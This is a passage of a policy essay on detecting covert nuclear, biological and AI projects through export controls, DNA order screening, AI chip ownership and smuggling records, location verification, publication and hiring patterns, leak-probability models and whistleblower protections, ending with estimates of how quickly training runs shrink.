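A purchase gives more warning when few companies sell the item, because investigators have fewer places to look, and when few innocent customers want it, because an order is then much stronger evidence of a dangerous project. Someone also has to compare the records, because a single invoice rarely looks alarming. Iraq bought more growth media for its bacteria than its hospitals could have used, but nobody added up the orders until inspectors did so years later. The aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy before 2002 were poor evidence of a nuclear programme,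 however carefully anyone compared the records, because the tubes suited an ordinary rocket.

### Nuclear goods and the Khan network

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on which goods to control. Its first list, published in 1978, covers equipment made specifically for nuclear use. Members export these goods only if the buyer accepts international safeguards. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the group added a list of dual-use goods, such as special steels and precision machine tools. A company must apply to its government for a licence to export a listed item, which gives officials a record of the buyer and the stated purpose. Many countries also have "catch-all" rules that cover unlisted goods when an exporter knows or suspects that a weapons programme will use them.

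Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how much a buyer could get before these controls were in place. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought steel tubes from a Dutch company, vacuum and gas-handling equipment from Swiss companies, and inverters from a British company. Many of these sales were legal because the rules at the time covered complete centrifuges better than their parts.

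The inverters, which supply the centrifuges' high-frequency current, were the most revealing purchase. The manufacturer had made similar ones for Britain's enrichment programme. In 1978 a British member of parliament, Frank Allaun, asked the government about the order. Britain tightened its export controls later that year, but a first consignment had already left. In April 1979 the United States cut off most of its aid to Pakistan because it was confident that the country was building an enrichment plant. Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998, although it probably could have built one by the mid-1980s. The purchases therefore gave other governments several years of warning, which they did not manage to use.

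Khan later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. His network supplied designs and parts to Iran from 1987, worked on an entire enrichment plant for Libya from 1997, and also supplied North Korea. For the Libyan order, the network had its own parts made instead of relying on Urenco's suppliers. A Malaysian engineering company produced thousands of them and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the parts travelled through Dubai, a hub for international trade. Export lists were of little help against the network because it could create new suppliers in countries that did not enforce them.

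British and American intelligence agencies found the Libyan deal anyway. A British official inquiry chaired by Lord Butler reported that by April 2000 analysts had linked Khan to the supply of enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, which they thought was Libya. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later said that American spies had penetrated the network over several years. The agencies kept watching the network to learn more. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya announced that December that it would give up its nuclear programme, although it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

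This warning came in time, because Libya did not yet have a working enrichment plant. But it came largely from people inside the network, and the shipping and purchase records became useful once the agencies knew whose to examine. Iran's case is less encouraging, because its dealings with the same network began about 15 years before outsiders identified the plant at Natanz.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

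Biologists who need a particular gene often send its sequence to a specialised company, which makes and ships the DNA. Many of these companies check both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with genes from dangerous organisms and genes for toxins. If it finds a match, a staff biologist examines the order, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Staff also check the customer's identity and institution, and whether the order fits their work. They can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

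Most people who order a gene from a dangerous organism are developing vaccines, medicines or diagnostic tests, so a company can infer little about a customer's purpose from a match alone. It can learn more from the customer check, particularly when someone with no relevant laboratory orders a sequence that few people need. No government agency routinely receives all the orders, so the records are more likely to help investigators who already have a suspect than to reveal a new one.

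The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body founded in 2009, has a common screening procedure for its members. It has long estimated that they account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but outsiders cannot easily check this figure. Tests have found gaps in the screening.

The main measures in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union differ in how far they compel anyone to screen:

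| Place | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Screening framework, 2024 | Tells researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Would require companies to screen, but binds nobody until the European Parliament and member governments adopt it |

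Other laws are already binding. The United States restricts who may possess certain organisms and some of their genetic material, and many countries require export licences for such material. But these laws do not impose a general duty on companies to screen DNA orders, so screening still depends largely on their own commitments.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

AI chips come from far fewer suppliers than DNA does. Koopmanschap and Barten describe several stages of production that only a few companies can carry out. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Each stage requires expensive equipment and long experience, so a new supplier cannot easily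 enter the market, and a secret factory for the most advanced chips is currently infeasible.

A register of individual chips would also work the same way for small sites as for large ones, whereas satellite images become much less useful for sites below about 10 megawatts. However, Koopmanschap and Barten expect chips to become easier to steal during transport if a dangerous project needs fewer of them.

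No complete register of this kind exists. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by Epoch AI to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, not individual chips, since Epoch AI elsewhere describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3 per cent of the world total.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers who owns AI chips from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, without tracking individual chips. Epoch AI estimates total sales from statements by Nvidia and other manufacturers, then divides them among the known large customers. A manufacturer may record a sale when it delivers chips to a company that assembles servers, weeks or months before anyone switches the chips on. The estimates do not give the chips' locations, and they attribute rented chips to the cloud company that owns them rather than the AI developer that uses them.

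The other 4.5 million H100-equivalents are mostly not hidden. About 1.12 million belong to companies in China, which bought them through official channels or obtained them from Huawei, the main Chinese manufacturer. Another 3.36 million belong to a mixed group of owners:

- Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. There are dozens of these, and the largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity.
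- Companies in "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support. These projects made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.
- Businesses that buy chips for their own use, for example to keep their data private.
- Research organisations such as the American national laboratories.

CoreWeave alone may account for a fifth to a quarter of this group, if its data centres hold 800 to 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Better information about a few dozen companies would therefore shrink the unexplained share considerably. Purchases by a front company would also fall in this group, because the manufacturer would record an ordinary sale to a little-known customer. A covert project could also use some of the 15.7 million with a known owner by renting computing from a well-known cloud company.

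### What smuggling cases reveal

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that evades these controls is the best available test of whether purchase records can reveal hidden compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If manufacturers had recorded all of these chips as sales to the mixed group of smaller owners, they would account for about a fifth of that group's recorded computing power.

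In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server manufacturer, and two other people with diverting servers to China (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026). They allegedly sold servers containing Nvidia chips to a company in South-East Asia that concealed the real buyers. The manufacturer's own compliance staff apparently did not detect the scheme, according to a view quoted in Fortune (2026). The front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to the indictment, which explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China.

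Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a less certain case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that American authorities are investigating the company, which says it complies with export laws and will cooperate. The missing processors could be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

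Researchers have also looked for smuggling in public records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese government records and trade data from South-East Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares what China recorded as server imports from Malaysia with what Malaysia recorded as exports to China. The amounts that these methods bring to light differ enormously:

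| Evidence | What it shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation of Super Micro staff | Alleged sales of $2.5 billion to a front company | Epoch AI |
| Megaspeed's imports compared with Nvidia's count | About 50,000 processors unaccounted for | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and Malaysian customs totals, 2024–25 | $3.8 billion of imports but $0.6 billion of exports | Epoch AI |
| Individual shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023–25 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | C4ADS |
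| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million | C4ADS |

The individual shipments are worth about half of one per cent of the alleged Super Micro sales. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents and considers its totals almost certainly too low. Such records can identify a route and the companies on it but are a poor guide to how much passes through it.

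Customs totals cover more of the trade but contain less detail. The gap of $3.2 billion between the Chinese and Malaysian figures is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different valuations or goods that pass through a third country, and not every server contains restricted chips. The gap also does not identify the buyers. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Officials therefore already suspected the route before Epoch AI published its comparison in September 2026.

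Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Public allegations up to the end of 2025 add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI first reduces this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It then divides by an assumed detection rate:

smuggled chips = credible detected cases / share of cases detected

Its central assumption for that share is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The researchers based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is not a measurement of chip smuggling. They made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

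This agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because both ranges are very wide and both estimates rely partly on the same news reports. The method based on sellers follows earlier work by CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's own figure for that year, 169,000, is similar partly because of the shared method.

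Reporters could find sellers in China because selling the restricted chips is legal there and sellers need customers. The reporters found dozens of distributors, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others thousands at a time. A government project that arranged its own imports would leave much less of this evidence. The total number of smuggled chips also doesn't show whether they are spread among many small buyers or held in one hidden data centre, which would be much more worrying.

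Most of the evidence came too late to prevent the purchases. The alleged Super Micro sales were made in 2024 and 2025, but the charges followed in 2026. The Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. Even a physical check does not always help. One broker's order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI still includes it in a list of alleged diversions that excludes attempts known to have failed.

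A buyer can avoid smuggling by renting chips that stay abroad. Chinese companies could generally do this legally, subject to sanctions and rules on how they used the chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator may also need a licence to start supplying such customers from chips it already has. Customs records don't show when an operator changes customers, so officials would need its rental records.

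### Rules on chip location in 2026

An export licence records where a chip is supposed to go. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require companies to verify where exported chips actually are. Infobae, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements or a signal the chip sends when it goes online. The reliability of a sworn statement depends on who signs it. The signal would be the hardest of the three to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, also found it the cheapest.

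Measuring how quickly a chip replies to a server at a known place is one way to check its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time / 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. This method can confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in. The chip must also be online and able to prove its identity, so that another device cannot reply in its place.

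The companies have been sceptical in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster said the representatives never put it in writing.

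*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that pressure on Nvidia increased in November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. Even if each counts as three H100-equivalents, 100,000 processors would be only about 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the ownership estimates.

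Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package. The Chip Security Act would let officials locate diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before going online.

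International rules would require states to reveal where their chips are, which some may consider too sensitive. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. But a chip register, like nuclear safeguards, could miss undeclared sites. This could happen if chips left the supply chain before anyone registered them.

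### Borrowing methods from banks

A 2026 proposal would adapt the methods banks use against money laundering to find hidden AI projects. Analysts would combine public records on company ownership, server imports, building permits, electricity connections and job advertisements with satellite images and data on water use. Each record might look innocent on its own, but a new company with an obscure owner deserves more attention if it also imports servers, rents an industrial site and advertises for data centre engineers. The proposal is only an outline, and nobody has tested it on known AI projects and innocent ones.

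*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests a version with more legal force. Governments could require banks to report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and then compare the reports with customs data. American banks already have to file suspicious activity reports when a transaction may involve a crime. In the early 2010s, one of these reports led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and the case resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

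One success among millions of reports is little evidence of how well the system works. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of about 4 per cent of the reports. If that share applied to all 19 banks, about 26,000 reports would have led to an inquiry, or one for every 600 alerts. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this and related work and spent about $2.4 billion, which is roughly $150 per alert or more than $90,000 per inquiry.

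These figures come from an industry that wants lighter rules, and the spending covers more than suspicious activity reports. A report without a recorded inquiry is not necessarily a false positive, because investigators may find it useful years later. But Europol, the EU's police agency, similarly reported in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports further.

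Banks also have a reason to report too much, because a regulator can fine a bank for missing a criminal, but the bank loses little by reporting an innocent customer. Chip sellers would probably do the same if they faced similar penalties. Innocent customers could then face delays or lose access to chips, and the banks' own spending does not include this kind of harm.

The number of reports about AI hardware would depend heavily on how large a purchase has to be to trigger one. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold so far would fill about 2,000 sites of 10,000 each, and officials could examine that many buyers individually, even if most were obviously innocent. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that no one should keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000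 in 2025, and the chips sold so far would make up more than 1.2 million of them. A reporting system with that threshold would be much more like the one in banking.

Some of the proposed records overlap, and a cryptocurrency mine could match on building permits, electricity connections, water use and satellite images at once. Advertisements for AI engineers and import records for AI chips would be better additions, because a mine needs neither. The system would also miss projects in countries that publish few records, and a buyer who expects scrutiny could buy through shell companies or use older chips.

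The method looks more useful for examining a particular company than for searching the whole economy. In Megaspeed's case, neither the import total nor the number of processors at its sites was suspicious on its own, but comparing them showed that about 50,000 processors were unaccounted for. Analysts could have estimated the imports from public trade records, but they would have needed access to the sites to count the processors.

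## Hiring, publications and informants

Purchase records are of little use in detecting a project that buys nothing unusual, and much AI research requires no unusual purchases. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But such a project still needs people who understand the subject. Before joining it, they probably published papers, held known jobs and had colleagues who would notice if they left.

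### The missing fission papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States had a secret bomb project when he found that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. He knew the field well enough to notice the gap, having discovered with a colleague in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them. After the German invasion in 1941 he trained as an air force engineer but kept pressing for nuclear research to resume. The New York Review of Books, reviewing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, recounts that he failed to convince either his colleagues or government officials. He then noticed the gap in the journals and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

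The gap in publications was a very early sign of the bomb project. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the project, describes how a group of physicists tried in spring 1939 to stop publication by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and papers continued to appear freely for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. The historian Spencer Weart writes that this self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year after the first attempt. It therefore began well before the US Army took over the project in 1942, at a time when there were no large factories to photograph.

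Accounts differ on how long the silence had lasted when Flyorov wrote his letter. The Linda Hall Library gives two years. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance of the papers to the end of 1940, which would make the silence about 16 months long.

The lack of American papers on fission was weaker evidence of a bomb project than accounts usually suggest, because American scientists were publishing less about many subjects. In the early 1940s TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship of all American scientific publications. So much new research was secret that *The Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one.

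The same reasoning could have led an American in early 1942 to take the lack of Soviet nuclear papers as a sign of a bomb project that did not yet exist. Most Soviet physicists had moved to war work in 1941, and their nuclear research had stopped. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, spent part of that year protecting warships from magnetic mines.

Flyorov was right about the United States, but his letter may have had little effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw it. Soviet intelligence had been receiving secret reports on foreign atomic research since autumn 1941. Kovalchuk and colleagues attribute the decision to resume uranium research in September 1942 to the opinions of several scientists, supported by intelligence. The missing papers suggested that a project existed, but they could not show where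 it was or how far it had got, and much of that detail came from spies' reports.

### How inspectors read scientific literature

The IAEA collects and analyses scientific publications as part of its safeguards work. Its analysts use a "physical model", which describes the known routes to weapons-grade material and the signs each step might leave. They look for publications about those steps and compare them with what the state has declared. States with an Additional Protocol must declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material. When a paper describes undeclared work, inspectors can ask about it or request a visit.

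In 2005 the IAEA reported that publications by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority had pointed to undeclared nuclear work. Egypt said it had not declared the work because it had understood its obligations differently. The experiments were small, and satellites would probably not have revealed them. But the scientists had published the work themselves, so the case does not show that reading the literature would expose a project whose staff were forbidden to publish.

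A sudden increase in papers on a subject can have many innocent causes, such as new government grants or a discovery elsewhere that makes the subject fashionable. In 2020, scientists around the world began publishing on coronaviruses because of the pandemic. An analyst who treated growing interest in a dangerous virus as a sign of weapons work would have suspected almost every country that does biological research.

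A halt in publishing is just as ambiguous, because researchers also stop publishing when their funding ends, their experiments fail or they join a company that keeps its methods secret. Leading AI companies already withhold many details of their methods from competitors, so the absence of papers about a new training technique is weak evidence of a covert project. An international agreement on AI could add to the ambiguity. One measure in Scher's catalogue would require researchers in sensitive areas to submit their results for review before publication, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell a secret project from ordinary compliance.

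Comparing publication rates in neighbouring subjects can help. If papers on fission had disappeared while papers on other nuclear physics continued at the usual rate, Flyorov would have had a stronger case.

### Mirror life

Publications can also give warning when nobody is hiding anything. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in its DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed.

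The group feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, because immune systems identify many microbes by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect mirror bacteria. If mirror bacteria could also find enough food, they might spread with little to stop them. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, and that doing so would take large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that researchers not create mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts to do so.

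The warning about mirror cells was possible because researchers had openly discussed making them as a long-term goal and had published their work on mirror-image molecules. Specialists in immunology, ecology and other fields could therefore examine the plan before anyone carried it out. Some of the signatories had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

The Australian mousepox researchers had also shown their plans to reviewers, who raised no objection to the possible outcome. Openness gave both groups of scientists a chance to notice the danger, but the mirror-life scientists had years to study it and included people with the relevant expertise. The mirror-life case is still poor evidence about covert projects, because a government that wanted such an organism as a weapon would not publish a research agenda. The warning may also have drawn such a government's attention to the idea.

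### What hiring can reveal

A job advertisement can list the skills an employer wants, the location of the work and whether applicants need a security clearance. It may appear months before a new building is ready. But an employer chooses what to put in an advertisement, and a covert project can use a front company or recruit privately. A government can also transfer existing staff without advertising.

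Staff moves are harder to disguise when the people are well known. In 1944 the laboratory at the centre of the Soviet bomb project had only 100 staff, including support workers, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, so its size would hardly have distinguished it from other institutes. But its leaders included several of the country's best-known nuclear physicists, and Flyorov left his war service in 1943 to work on the project. Following a dozen people would have given a better clue than counting staff, although foreigners had little chance of following them in wartime Moscow.

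Analysts can also compare the number of trained specialists with the number of known posts. This works like the material balance that inspectors drew up for Iraq's growth media:

unexplained specialists = people trained − known posts − people who retired, emigrated or changed field

The method could reveal an enormous programme, but its errors are large enough that it would probably miss a small one in its early years. If a country has trained 20,000 specialists and the estimate is wrong by 5 per cent, the error is 1,000 people, ten times the staff of Kurchatov's laboratory in 1944.

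AI has a fairly small pool of relevant specialists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of researchers relevant to the most advanced AI at thousands or tens of thousands. The lower figure covers the technical staff of the leading companies. A much broader definition of who can contribute, which includes all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies, gives tens of millions.

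Even the smaller pool would produce many false positives. In an invented example, 200 of 20,000 such researchers join a covert project in one year, and 10 per cent of the others leave their jobs for places that analysts cannot identify. The analysts would lose track of 2,180 people, of whom only about 9 per cent had joined the project. A cluster of departures would be more informative. If 50 people who had worked together all left in the same month without announcing new jobs, a coincidence would be much less likely, though they might have founded a company.

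A legal ban could make these records harder to interpret at first, because thousands of researchers would have to find other work at the same time. Scher expects such a ban to reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Once the researchers had settled into new jobs, later job changes might be easier to notice.

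Governments could also exploit a covert project's need to recruit. Scher suggests sting operations, in which officers pretend to be hiring for a banned project and see who accepts. Stings could also make real recruiters more cautious, since any candidate might report the offer. But officers could persuade people to break a law they would otherwise have obeyed.

A fair test of whether hiring data can reveal secret projects would use employers now known to have run them and similar employers that did not. Analysts would try to tell the two groups apart using only the job advertisements and staff records available at the time.

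### How likely someone is to talk

Insiders can reveal what satellite images and purchase records cannot, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a model of how long large conspiracies can stay secret. He was mainly interested in popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the Moon landings were faked, but the same calculation applies to a covert project.

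Suppose that each of N people has a small chance p of exposing the secret in any one year. If the number of people stays constant for t years, the chance of at least one leak is approximately:

chance of a leak = 1 − exp(−p × N × t)

N × t is the number of person-years spent keeping the secret. When the chance of a leak is small, doubling either the staff or the duration roughly doubles that chance.

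Grimes estimated p from three secrets that became public: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. For the surveillance case he used about 30,000 people and six years, or 180,000 person-years. Setting the chance of a leak to 50 per cent gives:

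p = ln 2 / 180,000 = about 4 in a million per person a year

The FBI case involved about 500 people over six years, which gives a rate of about 230 in a million, nearly 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest rate for his main results in order to be generous to the conspirators. The choice makes an enormous difference for small projects:

| Staff and duration | Chance of a leak at 4 in a million | Chance at 230 in a million |
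|---|---|---|
| 100 people for 5 years | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 people for 5 years | 2% | 68% |
| 100,000 people for 3 years | 70% | Almost 100% |
| 40,000 people for 15 years | 91% | Almost 100% |

Grimes's full formula differs slightly, and gives 89 per cent instead of 91 for the largest case.

Both rates are unreliable. All three secrets eventually came out, so a sample that included secrets still unknown would give a lower rate. The staff numbers make the rates too low, because most employees of the National Security Agency probably knew little about the programmes that Snowden revealed. If only a tenth of them knew enough to expose the secret, the rate per person who knew would be ten times higher. The Tuskegee study is also a strange example of secrecy, because its doctors published results in medical journals for decades.

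The model also assumes that everyone has the same constant chance of talking and decides independently. Real projects vet their staff and limit what each person knows. The political system matters too, since an American employee can contact a newspaper, while a Soviet scientist had no free press and risked prison or worse. If Smithson's figure of about 65,000 employees applied to the Soviet biological programme from 1973 to 1989, the lower rate would imply a 98 per cent chance of a leak, or about 88 per cent with half as many people. Yet no senior insider defected until the end of that period. This suggests that a closed society can keep a large project secret for longer than the model implies, although a single case cannot refute a probability.

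A leak also has to reach someone who can use it. The third row of the table roughly matches the Manhattan Project, which leaked to Moscow but not to Berlin. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, feared that the information from Britain might have been planted. Soviet scientists had to check everything in Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb themselves because they could not be sure it was reliable. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence shortened the Soviet project by about a year. Grimes's model does not cover invented reports such as Curveball's, which can cause a false alarm when there is no secret to reveal.

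### Protection for people who report AI projects

Employees are more likely to report a dangerous project if the law protects them from retaliation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that train the largest AI models when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who learns of a danger by chance may have to rely on more general laws.

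From August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an employee on a secret government project of that kind would have no breach of the Act to report. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations.

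These measures are better suited to known companies in countries with working courts than to covert state projects. A government that hides an AI programme is unlikely to protect the person who exposes it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore proposes anonymous international channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It also cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme as a model for financial rewards. The programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the commission collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A foreign government would probably pay no penalty, so an international version would need money from another source. Large rewards might also attract false reports.

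Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find covert projects. He also suggests interviewing researchers, perhaps with an official from their own country overseeing to prevent misconduct. Lie detectors could provide weak evidence, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Another proposal would require five or more employees from different parts of a company to state regularly that it is doing no banned research. Scher thinks a highly competent adversary could defeat this, but it would at least force several people to lie in writing.

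### When AI agents do the research

All these signals depend on a project needing people. AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, may reduce that need. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had produced more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though humans still supervised that work.

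OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

The companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. The figures also do not measure reductions in staff. A company whose agents write most of its code can keep the same researchers and attempt more projects, and it may hire more people to check the results. But a covert project could use the same tools to stay small. If agents let 100 people do work that previously needed 1,000, the project would have fewer specialists to recruit, and the chance of a leak over five years would be 0.2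 per cent instead of 2 per cent at Grimes's lower rate.

AI agents have no careers or former colleagues for outsiders to trace, and a project can copy them instead of recruiting more people. Scher expects them to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if a model is small enough to run on consumer hardware. But at sites that accept monitoring, inspectors could watch agents more closely than people, because monitoring software this way raises fewer legal and ethical objections. Inspectors could use automated classifiers to search the agents' instructions and outputs for banned research.

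That would not help with an undeclared site. Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at research. The chips would then be the remaining sign of the work, and they could fit in a data centre too small for satellites to identify, because running an existing model takes relatively few of them.

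## How long a warning lasts before the technology spreads

A covert AI project too small for satellites to find is dangerous only if it can achieve its purpose with little compute. That depends partly on how soon a cheap version of a technology follows the expensive first one, and this gap varies enormously between technologies.

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. North Korea, the most recent of today's nine nuclear states, carried out its first test in 2006. On average, one more of these states got the bomb every seven or eight years between 1945 and 2006. The first version was expensive, which fits the argument, but eight decades later, even with centrifuges, no version is cheap enough for a non-state group.

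The cost of building a virus from synthetic DNA fell much sooner. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook University reported making poliovirus this way after about three years of work. The next year, a team led by the biologist Craig Venter assembled a slightly smaller virus, which infects only bacteria, in two weeks. In 2018, Canadian researchers described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a genome almost 30 times as long as poliovirus's, from DNA that had cost them roughly $100,000. All three teams were experts, so these cases are better evidence of falling costs than of access for amateurs. Many DNA companies also screen their orders, an obstacle that money alone does not remove.

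### How quickly a training run shrinks

Training an AI model of a given ability gets cheaper because developers find better methods and data, which reduce the compute it needs, and because newer chips do more computing per watt. Suppose that a dangerous capability first needs a 100-megawatt data centre. The compute it requires then falls 3-fold a year, and chips do 1.6 times more work per watt each year. If the training run always takes the same time, the power it needs falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. It reaches 10 megawatts, below which satellite images may no longer reveal a data centre, after:

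ln(100 / 10) / ln(3 × 1.6) = about 1.5 years

If the compute requirement falls 6-fold a year instead, the interval is about one year.

The 3-fold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the source of the 6-fold rate. It combines results from many tests into a single capability score for each model. Models in the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2, share their training methods, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute buys. Any gain over time that extra compute does not explain counts as progress in methods or data:

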